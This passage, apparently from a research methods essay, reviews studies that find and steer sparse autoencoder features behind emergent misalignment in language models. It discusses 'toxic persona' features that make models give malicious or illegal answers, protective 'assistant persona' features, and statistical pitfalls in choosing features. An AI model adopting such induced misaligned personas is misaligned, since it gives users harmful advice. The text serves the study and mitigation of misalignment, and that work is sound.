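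Among ablations that had an effect on held-out prompts, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and this probe can only predict zero for features that never fire at the last token. The gradient had a smaller advantage in predicting the size of the effects, with an average error 11% to 30% below the probe's.

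The gradient is accurate only for limited changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a feature's maximum observed activation, the gradient gave the right direction of effect for nearly all features. It also picked the candidate with the largest effect in 16 of 28 groups, compared with three for the importance score that had selected the candidates and one for the probe. At five times that strength, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. Steering experiments often use large changes, so a gradient is better for choosing features than for replacing the experiment.

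### Ranking by change, then steering

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment combined an activation ranking with interventions. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad advice about car maintenance, leads a model to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues looked for the features responsible in GPT-4o:

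1. Rank 2.1 million features by how much their average activation on 44 prompts increased after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength, grade its answers, and keep the 40 features that produce the most misalignment.
3. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, and use the highest at which at most 10% of the answers are incoherent.
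4. Report the ten features that produce the most misalignment at those strengths.

The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with it made 57% of GPT-4o's answers misaligned, compared with none before steering. Steering with the weakest feature made 6% misaligned. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

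The toxic persona feature had only the tenth largest increase in activation, and the ten features were spread over ranks 10 to 573. Rank still gives some information about the effect of steering. If the two were unrelated, all ten features would fall in the top 573 of 1,000 only about 0.4% of the time. The first step was also fairly robust to the choice of text, since eight of the ten were still in the top 1,000 when Wang and colleagues ranked the features on examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts.

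Steering the original model shows that a feature can produce misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning works through that feature. A direction associated with villains may make any model talk like a villain. Wang and colleagues therefore also steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction along the ten features, which reduced their misalignment. This is better evidence that the features play a role in the fine-tuned models, though the test used the same 44 prompts.

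### Replication in open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the approach in four open models, but also selected features by their explanations before steering. About 20% of their candidates produced misalignment. They graded 240 answers per test, 30 to each of eight questions. The feature with the largest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on harmful advice had produced at most 35%. With 240 answers, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more if answers to the same question are correlated. Luck in choosing the best of about 120 candidates could therefore account for only a small part of the 62%.

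The size of a feature's activation shift did not predict how well it steered. The ranking could still be useful, because every candidate came from the top 200 of at least 131,000 features, and a correlation is hard to detect within such a narrow range. A comparison in three of the models is more informative. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. Even at their best strengths, these produced misalignment in only 0.06% to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by explanation. They searched over strengths for both groups, so the search alone cannot explain the gap.

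A large activation shift was therefore not enough to identify features that steer, and finding them depended heavily on the explanations. An explanation can be a good guide to what a feature's direction will make a model write, even though it is poor evidence that a difference between conditions is real. A researcher could test how much the ranking contributed by steering with features from outside the top 200 that have equally sinister explanations.

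The features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct misaligned models across all three domains of harmful advice, while another Gemma 2 feature reduced their misalignment to about 1%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tries another way to separate causes from by-products, which is to extract a group of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. The paper describes a matched random control as mandatory for such experiments.

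### Features that became less active

Wang and colleagues had studied the features that fine-tuning strengthened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activation decreased most. Increasing some of these features in misaligned models made the models behave well again. The most effective was an "assistant persona" feature, which is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Increasing it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. It also had the largest decrease in activation. If the size of the decrease were unrelated to the effect of steering, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the most effective feature also had the largest decrease.

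Many of the other features that corrected misaligned models did little to misalign the original model when the researchers reduced them. The persona features from the earlier study could both correct misaligned models and misalign the original. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that actively drive misalignment from features that protect against it.

Selection could explain part of this contrast. Wang and colleagues chose the persona features for their ability to misalign the original model, and the protective features for their ability to correct misaligned models. Each group should look better on the test used to select it than on the other test, even if the features do not fall into two types. They acknowledge this possible bias in a footnote comparing how well the two groups correct misaligned models. This bias cannot explain why the persona features did well on a test that wasn't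 used to select them, but it weakens the evidence that the protective features are a separate type.

### Ranking by attribution instead

Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the activation difference in the first step with attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Let a be the model's activations on a token, ā their average over many prompts, d the feature's direction, and g the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The attribution is

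−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The first factor is large if moving along the feature's direction would make the answer more probable, and the second is large if the activations are already far along that direction. A feature that could produce the answer but is at its usual level has an attribution of zero. They averaged the attribution over tokens, then subtracted the average for a good answer from the average for a bad answer to the same prompt. This requires only one model, as long as it shows the behaviour some of the time but not always.

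They tested the method on 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that changed the behaviour when steered than the top 100 by activation difference did, and their average effect was larger. One feature, associated with outrage and provocation, ranked first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and inappropriate endorsement by 40.

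Attribution did better in the comparison, but the two rankings differed in what they compared as well as in how they scored features. Attribution compared good and bad answers from one model, while the activation difference compared two models. Part of the improvement may come from pairing answers to the same prompt, which cancels differences in topic. Ranking features by activation difference on the same pairs would show how much of the improvement comes from the pairing and how much from the score.

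Other studies support selecting features by their effects on the output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that selecting this way improved steering in three language models, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, how selected features compared with random active features depended on where in the text the researchers intervened. Selected features changed the margin between answers more than random ones did at two kinds of position (0.187 against 0.146), but less at another (0.154 against 0.237).

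### Selecting again among interventions

A steering experiment is a direct test of a feature's effect, but keeping the best of many steering experiments is another selection. Suppose a researcher steers with 1,000 features, none of which has any effect, and grades 100 answers for each. If 1% of answers are bad anyway, the probability of five or more bad answers for one feature is

1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k) ≈ 0.0034

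where the sum runs over k = 0 to 4 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from 100. Three or four features will therefore seem to raise the rate of bad answers at least fivefold. If the researcher keeps the 40 features with the most bad answers, as in the second step of the persona study, these will average about 3.6%. On new answers they would average 1%.

Adjusting the strength can add to the bias. If a researcher tries eight strengths on a feature that has no effect, with 100 answers at each, the highest of the eight misalignment rates will average about 2.6%. Vetter and colleagues chose the strength that produced the most misalignment, subject to a limit on incoherence, so their procedure has this bias. Wang and colleagues chose the highest strength that kept answers coherent, which depends less directly on the misalignment they then reported.

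How much this matters depends on the base rate and the size of the effect. A rate of 57% or 62% is far too high to be luck. The persona features that produced 6% to 9% are more likely to look stronger than they are. The relevant base rate is the rate of misalignment in a model steered with an arbitrary feature, because steering alone can disturb the answers. In the experiments of Vetter and colleagues it was below 0.2%, so a feature that produced even 5% misalignment would be very unlikely to have done so by chance.

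A Bonferroni correction protects against false discoveries in the second step. With 1,000 features, 100 answers each and a base rate of 1%, a feature would need at least eight bad answers to pass. But the measured rates of bad answers for the features that passed would still be inflated, for the same reason that activation differences are inflated when they pass a threshold.

### Fresh evaluation of the chosen features

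An unbiased estimate requires new answers, generated after the researcher has fixed the features, the steering strengths and the grading rule. The prompts should also be new, because the features and strengths may suit only the original ones. Wang and colleagues partly did this by testing their ten features on a broader set of 179 prompts, some of which overlapped with the original 44. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced illegal recommendations in 54% of answers to the relevant prompts but did not increase factual errors.

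In the example, the first sweep takes 100,000 answers, while testing ten chosen features on 500 new answers each takes only 5,000. With a base rate of 1% and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, a feature passes if at least 13 of its 500 answers are bad. A feature that truly raises the rate to 5% would pass more than 99% of the time, while a feature with no effect would pass about one time in 500. These figures assume independent answers, so it is better to use 500 prompts with one answer each than ten prompts with 50 each.

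The researcher should also steer random features at comparable strengths to measure the base rate, and should report all ten results, including failures. To support a claim about two types of feature, such as drivers and protectors, the researcher needs to test both groups in both directions on the new prompts. If a protective feature still corrects misaligned models on those prompts but does not misalign the original model, that would support the distinction with evidence that was not used to select the feature.
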